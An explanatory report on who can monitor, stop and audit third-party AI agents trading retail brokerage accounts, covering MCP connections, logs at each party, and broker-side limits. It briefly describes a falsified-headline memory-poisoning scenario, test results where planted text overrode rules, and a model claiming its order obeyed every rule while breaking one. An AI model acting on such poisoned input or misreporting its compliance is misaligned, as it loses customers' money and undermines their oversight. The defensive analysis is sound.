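# Monitoring and Auditing Third-Party AI Trading Agents: Who Can Check What an Agent Does with Customer Money

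## How an outside AI agent comes to trade a customer's account

A third-party AI trading agent is an AI system, not supplied by the broker, that places orders in a person's brokerage account with that person's permission. Most consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, plus software that lets the model look things up and take actions. Retail brokers began offering official connections for these agents early in 2026. Adoni (2026) dates the start to about six months before August in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*.

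Automated trading is decades old, but when a bank or hedge fund trades by algorithm, one firm writes the program, runs it and is responsible for the result. With a third-party agent, these roles fall to different parties, who may have no contract with one another. This makes it hard to check whether the agent did what the customer told it to do.

Five parties are involved. The customer owns the money and authorises the agent. The platform is the broker or exchange that holds the account and accepts the agent's orders. The agent developer builds or configures the agent, and the model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the underlying AI model. The regulator sets and enforces the rules for the platform. In the United States, the regulators are mainly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own rule-making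 body.

One party can fill two of these roles. A customer who types trading instructions into ChatGPT is also, at least in part, the agent developer. In other cases the developer is a separate party. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, for example, is a manual for a service where users create or copy agents and link them to their own brokerage accounts. The service stores the link under the user's account on the service, and by default a "live" run does everything except send the orders. A customer who trades this way depends on a developer, a model provider and a broker.

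### From connection to filled order

The best-documented case is Robinhood, a US brokerage app. On 27 May 2026 it launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect agents of their own choosing to a dedicated account (Robinhood, 2026). The product began as a beta test and covered only equities. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a vice president of product, told Fortune (2026) that Robinhood wanted early adopters "to bring their own tools" and hoped to learn from them.

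Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy $100 of a certain stock every time its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes this rule among its sample instructions and describes the steps she has to take.

The customer first adds the address of Robinhood's trading server to the settings of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or another AI product. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. The service publishes a list of "tools", each with a name and a description, and the agent's software shows that list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the software sends the request to the service and returns the result to the model. Because the standard is open, Robinhood does not have to build a separate connection for each AI company, and a customer can connect an agent that nobody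 at Robinhood has heard of.

Next she must sign in to Robinhood on a desktop computer to authorise the agent, and Robinhood prompts her to open the dedicated account. Legally, this is another self-directed individual account. A customer may hold up to ten of these, and she must already have an ordinary one in good standing. The new account starts empty, so she moves in, say, $1,000.

The customer authorises the agent to place trades only in the dedicated account, but it can read the details of all her Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions, balances, transactions, order history and watchlists. A customer who risks $1,000 on an experiment therefore also shows the AI company everything else she holds at the broker.

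The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to Robinhood's server. An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. Seven looked up information such as the customer's buying power and open positions, whether a given stock could currently be traded, and live quotes for up to twenty stocks at a time. Another simulated an order and returned any warnings, one placed orders, and one canceled them. At that stage the agent could place only "long" orders, so it could buy shares and sell what it had bought but could not bet on a fall by selling borrowed stock.

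After the agent gets a quote, the model, running on its provider's computers, takes in the customer's instruction, the price data and the account details, and generates the next step: another look-up, a message to the customer, or an order. How much the model decides depends on the mandate, which is what the customer has authorised the agent to do, including limits on money, products and risk. The 2 percent rule leaves it little to decide. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves nearly every decision to the model. Even when given the same instructions, leading models made wildly different decisions in recent public contests where they traded real money, Adoni reports, and most of them lost money and traded too much.

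The customer can have the agent show her a preview and wait for her to confirm, or she can let it trade without asking. Robinhood's brokerage arm receives the order and sends it to a trading firm or an exchange, and those firms pay Robinhood for the orders, as The Information explains. Once the order fills, she gets a phone notification, and the trade appears in an activity feed with her running profit or loss. She can disconnect the agent with one tap.

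The Information also reports that the customer or the outside AI company pays to run the model, while Robinhood earns money from the orders. A broker in that position gains from more agent trading without having to run, or even choose, the agent.

### Control, monitoring, supervision, audit

Robinhood disclosed at the foot of the launch announcement that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents." People often use these words loosely, but much of the argument over third-party agents depends on distinguishing between them.

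A control is any limit on what the agent can do. The customer's $1,000 balance is one, since the agent cannot trade with the savings in her other accounts. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market, such as a rule that rejects any single order above $500. Monitoring means watching the agent's activity while it trades, so that someone can step in. For example, the customer disconnects the agent after getting three purchase alerts in an hour on a day when the stock has barely moved.

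Supervision, in the narrow sense used here, is the legal duty of a regulated firm to oversee its business and staff for compliance with the rules. A compliance officer at a brokerage who reviews a salesperson's orders to meet that duty is supervising. The customer who watches her phone is only monitoring, because she has no such duty. An audit is an examination of records against a stated standard by someone independent of the agent and its operator. For example, an accountant with no stake in the outcome might check each of the agent's orders from one month against the 2 percent rule.

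Robinhood disclaims all four. (The remaining word, "recommend", concerns investment advice, and the legal force of the whole sentence depends on US brokerage rules.) Robinhood leaves the monitoring to the customer, who is the least equipped to do it. The customer is responsible for reviewing account activity and "ensuring the agent is operating as intended", and assumes all the risk of the agent's orders. Yet Robinhood warns in the same disclosures that fast AI-driven trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time."

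The disclaimer also appears to conflict with another statement in the announcement. Robinhood told customers that if a trade looks off, its support team can review exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent then did. The two statements can both be true if Robinhood looks only after a complaint and never during trading. Even so, a broker that can retrieve the customer's instructions would know much more about the agent than the disclaimer suggests, and which party holds which record needs further examination.

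### Agents a firm runs, agents a broker supplies, agents a customer brings

People use the phrase "AI trading agent" for three different arrangements, and the duty to check falls differently in each.

A financial firm may use an agent internally, for instance to help its own trading desk. The firm picks the vendor, signs the contract and sets the permissions, and it clearly has its usual duty to supervise the work. Even then, supervision is not easy. Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* reports that FINRA's oversight report for 2026 flagged autonomous agents as needing new supervision frameworks.

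A broker may also supply an agent to its customers. Robinhood tested one on its own staff and announced it on 29 September 2026 as Robinhood Agents. The customer names the agent, picks a model and gives instructions in plain English inside the app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the available models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off.

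The staff test shows how much closer the broker is to an agent of this kind. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which governed the test, the company logged and kept every prompt and output, the agent's stored memory and its actions. Anthropic ran the model under a data-processing contract with Robinhood that barred Anthropic from training on customers' data. Robinhood still refused responsibility for the trades, stating that the tester, "not Robinhood", directed the strategy and was responsible for the result.

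When the customer brings the agent, the broker may have neither. Robinhood tells customers that once their data reaches the AI company they chose, that company's terms govern it, not Robinhood's. The customer chose the agent, may have written it, and agreed to the model provider's terms on her own. This arrangement raises the question of who can check the agent, and the rest of this report focuses on it.

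The distinction between in-app and external agents is becoming less clear. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a newer product page, offers both side by side and repeats the disclaimer that Robinhood does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit "third-party AI agents". Robinhood has called its own agent a first-party product that runs on a third party's model, so a customer could reasonably wonder whether the disclaimer applies to the agent she set up in the app.

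### How many people use them

The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July 2026, about six weeks after the launch, against a customer base of 27.7 million, or about 0.25%. Fatehpuria described the use as mostly experimental. Some customers appeared to use the accounts more for research than for trading, while others compared an agent's results with their own or set several agents against each other.

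The count had more than doubled by 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) reported over 150,000 customers with agent accounts, all from the bring-your-own version. Robinhood added that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting", which overstates it, because most of the tools in the early list only fetch information and a single purchase may follow dozens of price checks. The calls average about 200 per customer per day, which is plausible for software that keeps checking quotes but absurdly high for small investors' trades.

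On the third-quarter earnings call of 27 October, available in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev put the assets in agent accounts at more than $250 million. That is roughly $1,700 for each customer in September's count, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform. The sums are still small, although Tenev described usage and trading as accelerating. The figure may no longer cover third-party agents alone, because Tenev spoke of trading through the in-app agents as already available, and they use the same type of account.

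The range of products an agent can trade has grown faster than the amount of money involved. Robinhood added options soon after the launch and said in July that crypto would follow. By October, customers could extend the MCP connection to Robinhood Legend, the company's platform for active traders. Options matter most for anyone checking an agent, because Robinhood warns that some options strategies can lose more than the customer put in. The dedicated account is the simplest control in the design, and it works best when the customer can't lose more than the deposit.

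### Other platforms

Other firms offer similar access, and at least one did so before Robinhood. According to Roberts, eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let users connect their own agents over MCP. Adoni adds IG Group and ThinkMarkets, whose plug-in, Chelsea AI, came out in June and lets Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT operate a trader's account. MetaQuotes and Spotware also have versions, which may matter more than any single broker's because the two companies own most of the third-party software that online brokers run on. Much like Fatehpuria, ThinkMarkets' chief executive, Nauman Anees, said most customers use the plug-in for analysis and research, though actual trading has picked up.

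Safeguards vary by platform. Some brokers, such as Robinhood, set up a separate account for the agent, and some block the agent from the customer's wallet. But Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with MCP connections allow Claude, so one model provider may hold part of the evidence about trades at nearly all of them.

Robinhood's spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for whatever the agents then do. Sophie Gerber, who runs the Australian regulatory-reporting company TRAction, largely agrees, and thinks a customer would be very unlikely to get an agent's trades declared invalid under brokers' current terms and conditions. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou, however, expects responsibility to come to follow capability, control and the power to prevent harm, so that a platform that monitored its market poorly could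 not plead that "the AI did it".

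## Who can see, stop and explain the agent's trades

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy $100 of a stock, and it orders 100 shares at $8 each. Her broker sees the $800 order as soon as it arrives and could refuse it. But the broker can't tell from the order alone whether the model misread the instruction or the customer typed "100 shares" by mistake.

A party that can see an agent's order may not be able to stop it or explain it. Seeing an order means having its details, such as the stock, quantity, price and time. Stopping it means blocking it or canceling it before it fills. Explaining it requires evidence of what the customer asked for, what the agent read and what the model produced. The platform can see and stop nearly everything that happens in the account, but it can explain little of it. The agent developer and the model provider have better evidence of the reasons for an order,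 but they may not know whether it filled.

The table below shows who can usually see, stop and explain an agent's trades when a customer connects an outside agent to a US broker. A customer who built the agent also has the developer's records and powers.

| Party | What it records | What it sees live | What it can halt | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her instructions and chat history, if she keeps them | Trade alerts, positions, profit or loss | The agent's connection; orders that have not filled | Whether the agent's stated reason is the real one |
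| Platform | The agent's requests, orders, fills, connection data | Every request and order | New orders, the connection, the whole account | The customer's instructions and the agent's reasons, unless someone sends them |
| Agent developer | Whatever its software logs, including orders it held back | Each run of the agent | The agent; orders it has not yet sent | Activity outside its software; changes inside a hosted model |
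| Model provider | Prompts, data given to the model and outputs, often for a limited time | Each call to the model | Access to the model | Whether the order filled; sometimes, whose account it is |
| Exchange, trading firm or clearing firm | Orders and trades that reach it | Orders that reach it | Orders that reach it; an exchange can also halt a stock | Usually, that an agent was involved |
| Regulator | Order reports from brokers and exchanges | Very little, because brokers report the next day | Trading in a stock; a firm's business, through legal action | The reasons for an order, until it obtains other parties' records |
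| Outside auditor | Its own working papers | Nothing, unless someone grants access | Nothing | Anything that the other parties withheld or deleted |

### What reaches the broker through the connection

The broker has a limited view of the agent's activity, partly by design. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, the full conversation stays with the "host", the application in which the customer uses the model. Each server, including the broker's, should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. If an agent reads an article through one server and buys stock through the broker's, the broker receives the order but not the article.

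A July revision from Model Context Protocol (2026) shows that a request carries the name of the tool, the values the agent has filled in, and the name and version of the software making the request ("my-app" in the published example). The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but does not require, that software identify itself on each request. Any program can send any name, and an app's name doesn't establish which AI model made the decision.

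The same revision removed the session number that tied a series of requests together. A platform that adopts the revision and wants to group the look-ups that led to a trade has to match them another way, such as by login, account and time. Platforms may still run older versions.

What an agent can send also depends on the broker's tools. Robinhood describes each of its early tools in one line, and none is for passing on the customer's prompt or the agent's reason. CrossTrade, a service that connects agents to the NinjaTrader trading platform, describes order requests in more detail in its *PlaceOrder* documentation. The agent supplies the account, instrument, side, order type and quantity, with a price and duration where relevant, but there is no field for a reason. CrossTrade also says the agent's prompt must require a human to confirm each order before the agent places it. But the prompt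 is on the customer's side of the connection, so nothing in the order request proves that anyone confirmed.

A broker could add a field for the agent's reason for each trade, but the agent would fill it in, and a model's account of its own decision may be wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, treats an agent's stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". The broker could use the stated reason to decide what to check, but would still need other evidence to check it.

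The broker can sometimes work out much of the reason for a trade without being told. If an agent requests a quote, simulates an order and places it a minute later, the broker's log contains the price the agent had just seen. If the agent follows a rule such as "buy $100 when the price falls 2 percent in a day", the broker already has the market data and needs only the rule to check the trade. If the agent was told to find little-known companies in the AI supply chain, the broker would also need the articles the agent read and the model's output, and even these might not show why the agent chose one company over another.

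Robinhood also collects data on where requests come from. According to ConductAtlas' *Robinhood Privacy Policy* (2026), a record of changes to the broker's terms, the policy in force from 18 August applies whether customers act "directly or through an external artificial intelligence (AI) agent". The data includes internet addresses, device identifiers and usage logs, and the agent's service may also pass on profile information. This data is useful for tracing a break-in, but it doesn't record the reason for a trade.

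### Robinhood's promise to review what the customer asked

These details matter for the apparent contradiction in Robinhood's launch announcement, where the company disclaims monitoring and auditing but offers to check disputed trades. Under the heading "Fraud Detection", Robinhood told customers that its support team "can review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and see what the agent did. For a third-party agent, the published design supports only the second of these. Robinhood can review the requests the agent sent it, but the customer's instructions to the agent are in a conversation that, under the standard, Robinhood's server should not be able to read.

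The promise also covers payments, because Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day. But the company can see even less of a purchase made with the card. Robinhood's support page, *Agentic Credit Card*, explains that the agent finds the goods and reaches the checkout on its own, and only then gets the card number from Robinhood. If the customer chooses to approve each purchase, Robinhood can have a record of her approval. Otherwise it has only a monthly limit and a charge from a shop, neither of which shows what she told the agent to buy.

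Robinhood could keep the promise in full for its own AI products. It logged prompts, outputs and memory in the staff test of its in-app agent. Under the agreement for Cortex Assistant, a conversational tool for paying subscribers, Robinhood also logs and keeps customers' queries and commands and the responses. In early November, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed a separate agreement for Cortex but none for external agents. The privacy policy refers customers to the general Customer Agreement for external agents.

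Robinhood may collect more from external agents than it has published, for example through an order field for the customer's instruction. More likely, support staff compare the agent's requests with the resulting orders and ask the customer for the conversation. In that case, "exactly what you asked" overstates what Robinhood has on record. The company could clarify this by publishing the fields in its order request and how long it keeps the data.

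Robinhood says in its disclaimer that it does not monitor or audit the agents, which is compatible with keeping records of the account. By late October, it was inviting customers to connect external agents and "monitor their activity" in the app, so it collects and displays the activity but leaves customers to monitor it. Keeping records does not mean that Robinhood reviews them, even for its own agent. In the staff test of that agent, Robinhood kept every prompt but warned testers not to complain through the chat, because it did not monitor prompts for complaints.

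### What it takes to stop an order

The broker has the most complete power to stop trading, since every order must pass through it. Brokers' contracts have long reflected this power. Robinhood's customer agreement of December 2020, which it quoted in a 2021 reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, let it restrict a customer's trading "at any time, in its sole discretion and without prior notice". A broker with that right can stop an agent's trading without first understanding the agent.

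The customer can disconnect her agent with one tap, but this may not cancel orders the agent has already sent. In the staff test, disabling the agent prevented new instructions but did not cancel any order that Robinhood had already received. The same probably holds for an outside agent, because an order at the broker no longer depends on the software that sent it. The customer therefore has to cancel open orders separately, and she is unlikely to have time to cancel a market order, which trades at once at the best available price.

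A customer has a better chance of stopping a trade if she sees the order beforehand. Finder, a comparison site, reports that customers can require an outside agent to show order details for approval, but that Robinhood was still extending its own approval feature to these accounts. An agent told to ask first may fail to follow that instruction. If the broker requires the approval, it will hold the order until the customer responds, regardless of what the agent does.

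A developer can stop an order before it reaches the broker. FinAgent Orchestration, for example, puts each proposed order through a "risk gate" that can reject it or cut its size. The gate rejects an order if there is no usable price or if the customer does not own the stock being sold. By default, it also caps each order at $25.

The model provider can suspend access to the model, but it has no direct control over the brokerage account. Suspending access can leave the customer worse off, so whoever halts an agent also has to consider what it was about to do. For example, if a customer relies on the agent to sell when a stock falls by 10 percent, and the agent stops working when the stock is down 8 percent, she still holds the shares and bears any further losses.

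Exchanges and trading firms can reject the orders that reach them, and an exchange can halt trading in a stock. These powers protect the market more than the individual customer, whose $800 mistake is unlikely to stand out. The clearing firm completes the exchange of shares and money after the trade. Robinhood's clearing firm, Robinhood Securities, is an affiliate, so it may be able to get account information from within the group that an unrelated firm could not.

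### Records at the developer and the model provider

FinAgent Orchestration's risk gate also shows why the broker's record can be misleading. If the model proposes buying ten shares of a $100 stock, the software's default cap reduces the order to a quarter of a share before it is sent. The broker sees a $25 purchase that looks cautious, while the developer's record shows that the model proposed spending $1,000. After each run, FinAgent Orchestration reports which orders the agent proposed, which the software rejected and why, and which it submitted. The broker never receives the rejected orders, which would tell anyone judging the agent more than the trades would.

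The model provider has the material closest to the decision, because it receives the instructions and data that the agent passes to the model and generates the output. But it may not know whose money is at stake. When a developer's server calls the model with the developer's own access key, the provider's customer is the developer, and the brokerage account holder may be mentioned only in the text sent to the model, or not at all.

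How long this evidence lasts depends on the provider's terms and the product. In late 2025, OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. It kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default when developers used its models through its programming interface. Anthropic also removed deleted consumer chats within 30 days, but could keep data for up to five years if the user allowed training on it. Both companies sometimes change these terms, and business customers can negotiate different ones.

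A conversation normally stays in the customer's account unless she deletes it, and both companies let users export their chats. An export can show what she asked, but it may leave out hidden instructions from the app or the exact version of the model. Both companies also reserve the right to disclose data to authorities when the law requires it. A court can also order a company to keep conversations it would otherwise delete, as a US judge did in 2025 when ordering OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

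A customer who disputes a trade should first make sure she keeps her chat with the agent. If she deletes it out of embarrassment after a loss, she may destroy the best evidence that the agent disobeyed her, and the provider's copy may be gone a month later.

A customer can also run the agent on her own computer. Robinhood's setup guide covers Claude Code and Codex CLI, which she can start from the command line. The program and many of its records are then on her machine, but the model usually still runs at Anthropic or OpenAI, so the provider has a temporary copy of what the program sent. If she instead downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can obtain and run, there may be no provider. The broker's log of requests may then be the only record of the agent's activity that she doesn't control.

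One advantage of running the model locally is that the customer can keep the exact files used to make the decision. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update hosted models, so the running version may differ from the one tested. But the customer can also edit, delete or lose her logs, and in a dispute she has a financial interest in what they show. Ren and colleagues rank self-reported evidence below records that someone else observed or that would show tampering. People who don't already trust the customer might therefore not believe her local log, even if it is accurate.

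### What US order audit trails capture

Regulators have their own record of orders, which does not depend on the customer's honesty. US brokers and exchanges report stock and options orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that the SEC required in 2012 so that regulators could track orders across firms. The reports include the security, side, quantity, price, order type and a code for the account, along with the times when the order was received, routed, changed, cancelled or executed. Brokers file them by the following morning, so regulators can use the CAT to investigate trades but not to stop them.

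The reports distinguish manual orders from electronic ones, and individual customers from institutions. But an order from an AI agent and an order the customer taps into her phone are both electronic orders for an individual's account. The reporting fields predate retail AI agents, and none appears to show whether an agent placed the order.

A regulator studying agent trading would therefore have to ask brokers which orders to look at. Robinhood should be able to identify them fairly easily, because outside agents can trade only in dedicated accounts and connect through a dedicated server. A broker that lets agents trade in ordinary accounts would need to have kept its own marker on each agent order.

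A marker would still not record the reasons for a trade. Ren and colleagues write that the order audit trail "still shows what an agent ordered, but no longer why." An investigator can compare a conventional trading program's orders with the rules written in its code, but a language model has no such rules to inspect. The model's written explanation can also differ from what drove the trade.

### Three failures

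The customer will probably be the first to notice the $800 purchase described earlier, from the alert on her phone. Robinhood has little reason to object to the order, because she has $1,000 in the account and 100 shares is an ordinary quantity. If the agent simulated the order before placing it, any warning went to the agent, which may not have passed it on.

Robinhood can prove that it received a request for 100 shares. The customer can use her chat to prove that she asked for $100 worth. If she used ChatGPT or Claude directly and the chat also shows the request sent to the broker, she may be able to prove on her own that the agent changed the amount. If a developer's software sat between the model and the broker, she also needs the developer's log, because the model may have produced the right figure and the software may have sent the wrong one.

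False news is harder to catch. Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical trade in Nvidia stock. An agent reads an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and notes in its memory that the company has good prospects. Two days later it buys 2,000 shares because of that note, and two days after that it buys 1,000 more. Nobody reviews the trades until the position loses money, more than a week after the headline. The orders would look normal to a broker. A retail customer would probably notice the problem only because of the loss, and if the stock had risen, perhaps nobody would have reviewed the trades.

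The broker can't prove the cause, because the headline never passed through its connection. An investigator needs a copy of the text the agent received, which the developer or the model provider may have, and the news service's archive, which can show that the service never published those words. The agent's explanation might accurately cite the upgrade as the reason for the trade, which would help to locate the headline but wouldn't reveal that it was fake.

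An agent's memory can also preserve the false belief after a 30-day log has expired, so an investigator might find no log of the headline behind a purchase made two months later. Such attacks have worked in tests. In AutoRedTrader, an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, 69 percent of the fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7 percent changed the trade.

When a credential is stolen, by contrast, the broker has the best evidence. When a customer approves a connection, the agent's software receives a token, a digital credential that it presents with later requests. FinAgent Orchestration stores these tokens in encrypted form. A thief who obtains a usable token could send requests to the broker without running the agent or the model.

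*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that handle money, looks for failures of this general kind, in which a breach in one layer of a system bypasses another layer's defenses and causes harm there. Here, the broker can check the token correctly and still admit the thief.

The platform has the best chance of noticing the theft first, if it checks for an unfamiliar internet address or device. Otherwise, the customer may learn of it from a trade alert. But the connection to Robinhood also gives the thief access to the data in all the customer's accounts, and reading that data doesn't trigger a trade alert.

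Proving the theft requires comparing the broker's log with someone else's. The broker might show that a request arrived at 3:12 a.m. from a new address, and the developer might show that its agent did not run that night. The model provider can support the developer's account by showing that the agent made no call to the model, if the provider's logs are complete and have not expired. A customer who runs both the agent and the model on her own computer has only her own log to show that the agent was idle, and she could have edited it.

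## Limits and monitoring a platform can apply from its own side

A broker can refuse an agent's order without knowing why the agent sent it. The broker holds the customer's money, knows what she owns and receives every order, and US rules already require brokers to run some checks of this kind. The broker checks an outside agent's order first against the account's balance, then against the list of products the agent may trade, then against any size limits, and finally asks for the customer's approval if she has chosen to require it. Loss limits, alerts and surveillance apply to trades that pass these checks, and as a last resort the broker can disconnect the agent.

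### Balance, products and size

The account balance is the crudest check and probably the most valuable. As long as the agent only buys stock with cash, the balance caps the loss from any failure, including one nobody foresaw. Borrowing weakens this cap. In the staff test of its in-app agent, Robinhood let testers open the account on margin (trading partly with the broker's money) and warned that they could lose more than they had put in.

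Separate funding also keeps the agent from trading the holdings the customer might most want it to fix. In its launch announcement, Robinhood suggested that an agent could analyze a portfolio for concentration risk and rebalance it. But if one stock makes up 60 percent of a customer's main account, the agent can see the problem but can't sell any of the stock. The customer has to place the order herself or move the shares into the agent's account, where separate funding no longer protects them.

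A platform can also restrict which products an agent trades and what it can do with them. Finder reports that by November, outside agents at Robinhood could trade stocks, options and crypto, but could not place multi-leg options orders or transfer, stake or lend crypto. The ban on transfers helps against theft because a thief with the agent's credentials can make bad trades but can't use the connection to send the customer's coins to another wallet. Product restrictions don't block risky products within a permitted category. A rule that allows stocks, for example, normally also allows leveraged funds, which trade like stocks but aim to multiply an index's daily moves.

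A less obvious drawback of the options restriction is that it can increase risk. A multi-leg order trades two or more options at the same time, and traders often use one leg to limit the loss on another. An agent that can't place such an order has to go without that protection or place the legs separately and risk a price move in between.

A cap on order size is good at catching an extra zero. If the agent sends an order for $50,000 instead of $5,000, a $5,000 cap stops it. The same cap lets through an $800 purchase that should have been $100, because $800 is an ordinary amount.

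The cap also applies to each order separately. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated stock market to test such controls in *TradeGauntlet*. They note that a check on single orders may reject an order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each at the same price. They closed this gap by capping the total quantity an account could have in open orders on each side of the market. A retail broker could go further with a position limit, which also counts the shares the account already holds.

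These limits also hinder legitimate trading. Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, to buy 40 units at low cost. It completed about 60 percent of the purchase, and the cap on total quantity lowered that by about 5 percentage points. A cap on sales can do more harm. A customer with $20,000 in a falling stock and a $5,000 order cap needs four orders to sell it all, so a platform would do better to set a looser cap on sales of shares the customer already owns.

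### Customer approval

An order that passes the automatic checks may still need the customer's consent. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes a design in which an outside AI can only draft an instruction. The customer opens it in the broker's own app, edits it if she wants to, and submits it herself. Instructions never become orders automatically, so an agent that ignores her wishes can't trade with her money without her approval.

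Customer approval catches mistakes that are obvious on the screen. A customer who asked for $100 of stock will probably notice an order for 100 shares costing $800. She is much less likely to notice that the agent is buying because of a false headline, since the order looks sensible and the agent's explanation may sound convincing.

Requiring the owner to approve each trade slows the agent and demands her attention. The agent can't act while she sleeps, and the market may move before she answers. The number of requests is a bigger problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for agents that deal across organisational boundaries, lists agents outpacing human review as a risk factor and adds that the time to intervene may run out unless designers build in review points. An agent that makes 30 purchases and 30 sales in a day would need its owner's approval about every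 six and a half minutes of the US trading session, and few people would read the sixtieth request as carefully as the first.

Asking customers to approve only large orders would help. Robinhood's credit card for agents lets customers require approval only for purchases above a chosen amount, as The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* explains. Users can also set a per-trade limit for Robinhood's in-app agents, according to 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股？*. Both kinds of threshold have the same weakness as the order cap, since an agent can do a lot of harm in small amounts.

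### Rules in the prompt and rules at the broker

A customer can also write her limits into the agent's instructions, such as "never put more than $500 into one stock". This costs nothing and works with any broker, but the model that proposes the order is also the only thing enforcing the limit.

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, tested the alternative of letting the AI propose transactions but not carry them out. A separate program uses fixed rules to check each proposal against the customer's or firm's mandate. If the proposal passes, the program issues a signed, single-use token that is valid for a short time and only for that exact transaction. The system that executes the transaction checks the token, so changing the amount or the recipient after approval makes the token useless.

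Researchers compared three designs on 36 unauthorised actions. The design that gave the agent direct access to execution accepted all 36. The design that put rules in the agent's prompt, as the researchers modelled it, accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none. All three accepted the 8 valid cases.

Which attacks the prompt-rules version blocked is more informative than how many. The 36 actions were nine kinds of attack, each repeated in four areas of finance. The prompt-rules version blocked excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals, all of which a single check of the proposal can reveal. It accepted proposals that relied on an outdated policy or contained planted text that overrode the rules. It also accepted those where someone used the same authorisation twice, or changed the recipient or payment route after the check. Better wording wouldn't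 prevent those later changes, because a check at the start can't catch them.

This supports little beyond a claim about mechanisms. Gong and colleagues used scripted cases and no live AI model, and they expected scores of exactly zero or 100 percent wherever a design either had or lacked a mechanism. The 20 out of 36 is therefore not an estimate of how often real agents break the rules in their prompts. The 8 valid cases also provide little evidence about how often the separated design would block a legitimate order. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary orders, 8 passes out of 8 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 31 percent. Only a quarter of the cases concerned investment.

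A broker that wanted to use this design for outside agents would also need to know the customer's mandate. It can enforce "no more than $500 in one stock" if the customer enters that limit in the broker's app, but not if she types it into ChatGPT and the broker never receives it.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models fail to follow rules they know. The study gave AI models $100,000 in a simulated account, told them the trading rules and asked for three decisions a day over ten days. For each decision, the model wrote an explanation and submitted an order, which a separate program then accepted or rejected.

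In one session, the rules banned trades at prices more than 10 percent away from the previous day's close. The model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that the stock had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price, stating that the order complied with every rule, and the program blocked the sale.

A model can do this because describing a rule and choosing an order that obeys it are separate tasks, and nothing ensures that the two outputs agree. In this case the model identified the condition, but the large gain was also a reason to sell, and it sold. The order broke a second rule, against reselling shares on the day of purchase. The model was less likely to follow this rule because its prompt omitted how many shares it had bought that day. A broker has this information for every account, which is another reason for the broker to run the check.

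Newer models also attempted forbidden orders. On average, the program rejected 8.9 percent of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5 percent of Claude Fable's and 18.9 percent of Kimi K3's. Astra's rate was low partly because it submitted no orders in about 42 percent of its sessions. All three models had more rejections when instructed to trade aggressively. Kimi K3's rate was 28.8 percent under an aggressive instruction and 9.0 percent under a conservative one. Luo and colleagues did not run those two groups on the same price paths, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. Still, a retail customer who tells her agent to trade aggressively should expect it to try to break the broker's limits more often.

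### Losing $9,000 without reaching a limit

A loss limit stops an account from trading once it has lost a set amount in a set period. It suits sudden failures, such as an agent that repeatedly buys a collapsing stock. But it also prevents any recovery the customer would have made through further trading, and it can trap her in a losing position unless it still allows sales. Robinhood's launch announcement mentions no loss limit among its controls for trading agents.

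Loss limits work much less well against slow losses. Suppose a $50,000 account has a $5,000 cap on each order and a rule that halts trading for the day after a 2 percent loss, which is $1,000 at the start. The agent makes 30 round trips a day, each a $5,000 purchase followed by a sale. Each round trip costs 0.1 percent, or $5, mainly because the agent buys at slightly higher prices than it can sell at. If its gains and losses from price moves otherwise cancel out, the agent loses $150 on the first day, which is too little to trigger the halt.

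The agent loses 30 × $5 = $150 a day. After 60 trading days it has lost $9,000, or 18 percent of the account, without reaching a limit. No order exceeded $5,000. The daily loss rose from 0.3 percent of the account at the start to just under 0.4 percent at the end, well below 2 percent. A position limit of $5,000 would not have helped either, because each sale returned the account to cash.

The customer might not notice for weeks. If each round trip typically gained or lost another $25 at random, a day's random swing would be about $137, nearly as large as the average loss, and about one day in seven would end in profit. Over 60 days, the random swings would typically add up to about $1,060, against a loss of $9,000. A platform can therefore detect problems with a rule that adds up results over many days that it would miss with a daily rule.

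The table below compares the two limits with three monitoring rules a broker could add, leaving the random swings aside.

| Rule | When it first triggers | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
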